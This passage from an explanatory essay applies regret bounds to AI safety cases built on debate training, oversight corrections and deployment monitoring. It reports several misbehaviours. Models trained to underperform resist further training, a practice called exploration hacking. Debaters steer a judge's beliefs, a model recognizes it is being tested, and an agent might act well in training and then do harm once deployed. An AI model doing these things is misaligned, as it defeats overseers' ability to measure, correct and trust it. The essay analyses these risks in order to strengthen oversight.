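A neural network's own outputs determine what it explores, so if it never tries the better strategy, the training record looks the same as if no such strategy existed. The regret bounds for Hedge and similar methods don't have this problem, because the algorithm determines how often the learner tries each option.

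The safety case therefore needs an *exploration guarantee*, which is evidence that the model isn't passing up substantial reward. Buhl and colleagues don't know how to get one and call this a major gap. One of their suggestions is to freeze one debater and train its opponent further. If the frozen debater's reward hardly falls, that is evidence that it wasn't holding back in its own training. Another is to take the best of many answers from a trusted model and use it to estimate how much a capable model should be able to find.

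In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained language models to underperform in selected areas. The models then resisted further training in those areas while performing normally on related tasks. Current frontier models sometimes reasoned explicitly about suppressing their exploration when they had enough information about their training. These results show that a model can resist in this way if someone trains it to, but not that models do so on their own in ordinary training.

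### Learning from a judge's verdicts

Most theory about debate assumes that the debaters already know how the judge will decide. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies how debaters could learn this. In each round, a proposer gives an answer, the proposer and a responder argue about it, and the judge announces which answer the debate supports. The debaters never see the true answer.

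In one of their examples, the same question with two possible answers comes up in every round, and the proposer can use one of two arguments. If the proposer uses the sound argument, the judge announces the true answer whatever the responder does. If the proposer uses the other argument, the judge announces whichever answer the responder names. The proposer starts with a random answer and a random argument, and changes them only after losing.

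The proposer has a 25% chance of starting with the wrong answer and the unsound argument. If the responder always agrees, a proposer that starts this way wins every round and never changes, so the expected number of errors over 100,000 rounds is at least 25,000. A responder that always objects reduces that number to at most 1.5.

Both responders minimize worst-case losses, because no responder can defeat a proposer that has the right answer and a sound argument. Lechner and colleagues therefore measure the responder's regret, which excludes rounds the responder could not have won. The number of wrong answers is at most the sum of the two debaters' regrets. But competing debaters that minimize regret can be wrong in half of all rounds on some problems where cooperating debaters err at most once.

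For cooperating debaters, Lechner and colleagues define a dimension that gives the exact mistake bound, as the Littlestone dimension does in ordinary online learning. This bound holds only if the judge is always right. If the dimension is d and the judge gives C wrong verdicts, then on some problems every learner must make on the order of Cd mistakes, and a randomized method makes at most 16Cd in expectation.

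For d = 10 and 100 wrong verdicts, that upper limit is 16,000 errors. With 100 altered corrections in the original running example, Hedge makes at most about 244 errors. At 1,000 wrong verdicts, 1% of the total, the limit for debate exceeds the number of decisions. Buhl and colleagues expect judges' random errors to cancel out over training. Lechner and colleagues analyse the worst case, so this may be true of typical debates, but the safety case would need evidence for it.

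Experiments give some support to debate as a training method. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), training through debate prevented the collapse in accuracy that occurred when models learned from an AI judge without an opponent. Accuracy levelled off below what training with known right answers can achieve. The experiments used questions with checkable answers, so it is still unknown whether the benefit extends to other questions.

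Correct verdicts also do not limit a debate's other effects. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can often choose among several winning arguments, and can use that choice to influence the judge's other beliefs. Regret measured on verdicts would not include this influence.

### Whether a correction carries over

Halving finds the correct threshold among 1,024 after at most ten errors because every correction applies to many requests. An agent that learns it should have referred a request with score 500 also learns to refer everything above 500. If each correction instead changed the agent's behaviour only for requests with exactly the same score, the agent would have to learn 1,024 separate answers. The mistake bound would rise from 10 to 1,024, and Hedge's regret bound would rise from 589 to about 5,960.

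How far a correction to a language model carries over to other situations depends on the kind of training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied older versions of Anthropic's language model Claude that had sometimes behaved badly in tests with fictional ethical dilemmas. Training on cases similar to the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people on their ethical dilemmas worked better and cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow, and on stories about AI systems behaving well, also led to improvements that carried over to other situations.

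The effect of a correction also depends on what a model has learned before. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended behaviour before the usual alignment training. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values, depending on which documents they were trained on.

These results are compatible with a regret bound, which applies only to situations that the system actually meets and learns from. But they make the bound hard to calculate in advance, because nobody knows the Littlestone dimension that would describe how a particular network generalizes. The same hundred corrections may remove a whole class of errors in one model and only a few errors in another. An agent that generalizes poorly can still have sublinear regret, but its overseers may have to correct it many more times.

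The UK AI Security Institute points out in its research agenda on learning theory that a model can do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting. Continued training deals with this only if overseers notice the unsafe actions and have time to correct them.

### Whether tests show ordinary behaviour

Evidence from tests is useful only if the system behaves the same way when it isn't being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how Anthropic's tests found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but the model had recognized that they were tests.

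Even a small difference in behaviour can badly distort an estimate. If an agent errs on 0.1% of 5,000 reviewed decisions and 2% of the other 95,000, extrapolating from the reviews gives a total of about 100 errors, but the true total is about 1,905.

This violates the query-agnostic condition, and it matters more for tests before release than for random review of real decisions, because artificial scenarios often contain clues that they aren't real. If the overseer reviews real requests and chooses them only after the agent has acted, the agent has no such clues to recognize. The safety case by Buhl and colleagues avoids unreviewed decisions by putting every answer and action through a debate. It still has to rule out an agent that behaves well in training and waits for a chance in deployment to do harm before anyone can retrain it.

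### Measuring regret in deployment

The experiments with current models mostly report test scores, which do not measure regret over a long deployment. An organisation that keeps training its agent could estimate regret directly by reviewing a random sample of real decisions and running several fixed versions of the agent on the same requests. The estimated regret is the live agent's errors minus those of the best fixed version, scaled up to all decisions.

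With 5,000 random reviews out of 100,000 and an error rate of about 1%, the estimate of the agent's total errors would have a 95% margin of roughly ±280. That is enough to detect a regret as large as Hedge's bound of 589, provided the comparison with the fixed versions adds little further uncertainty. Repeating the measurement over longer periods would show how regret grows. Regret that doubles when the number of decisions quadruples is consistent with the √T rate, but if regret also quadruples, the system's average gap per decision from its comparator isn't shrinking.

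Such a measurement leaves out any harm the agent caused by changing which requests arrive, because the fixed versions face the same requests as the live agent. It also covers only the sequence that occurred, whereas the theorems cover every sequence. Testers could narrow this gap by sending difficult requests and checking how quickly the agent recovers, but they can't try everything an adversary might.
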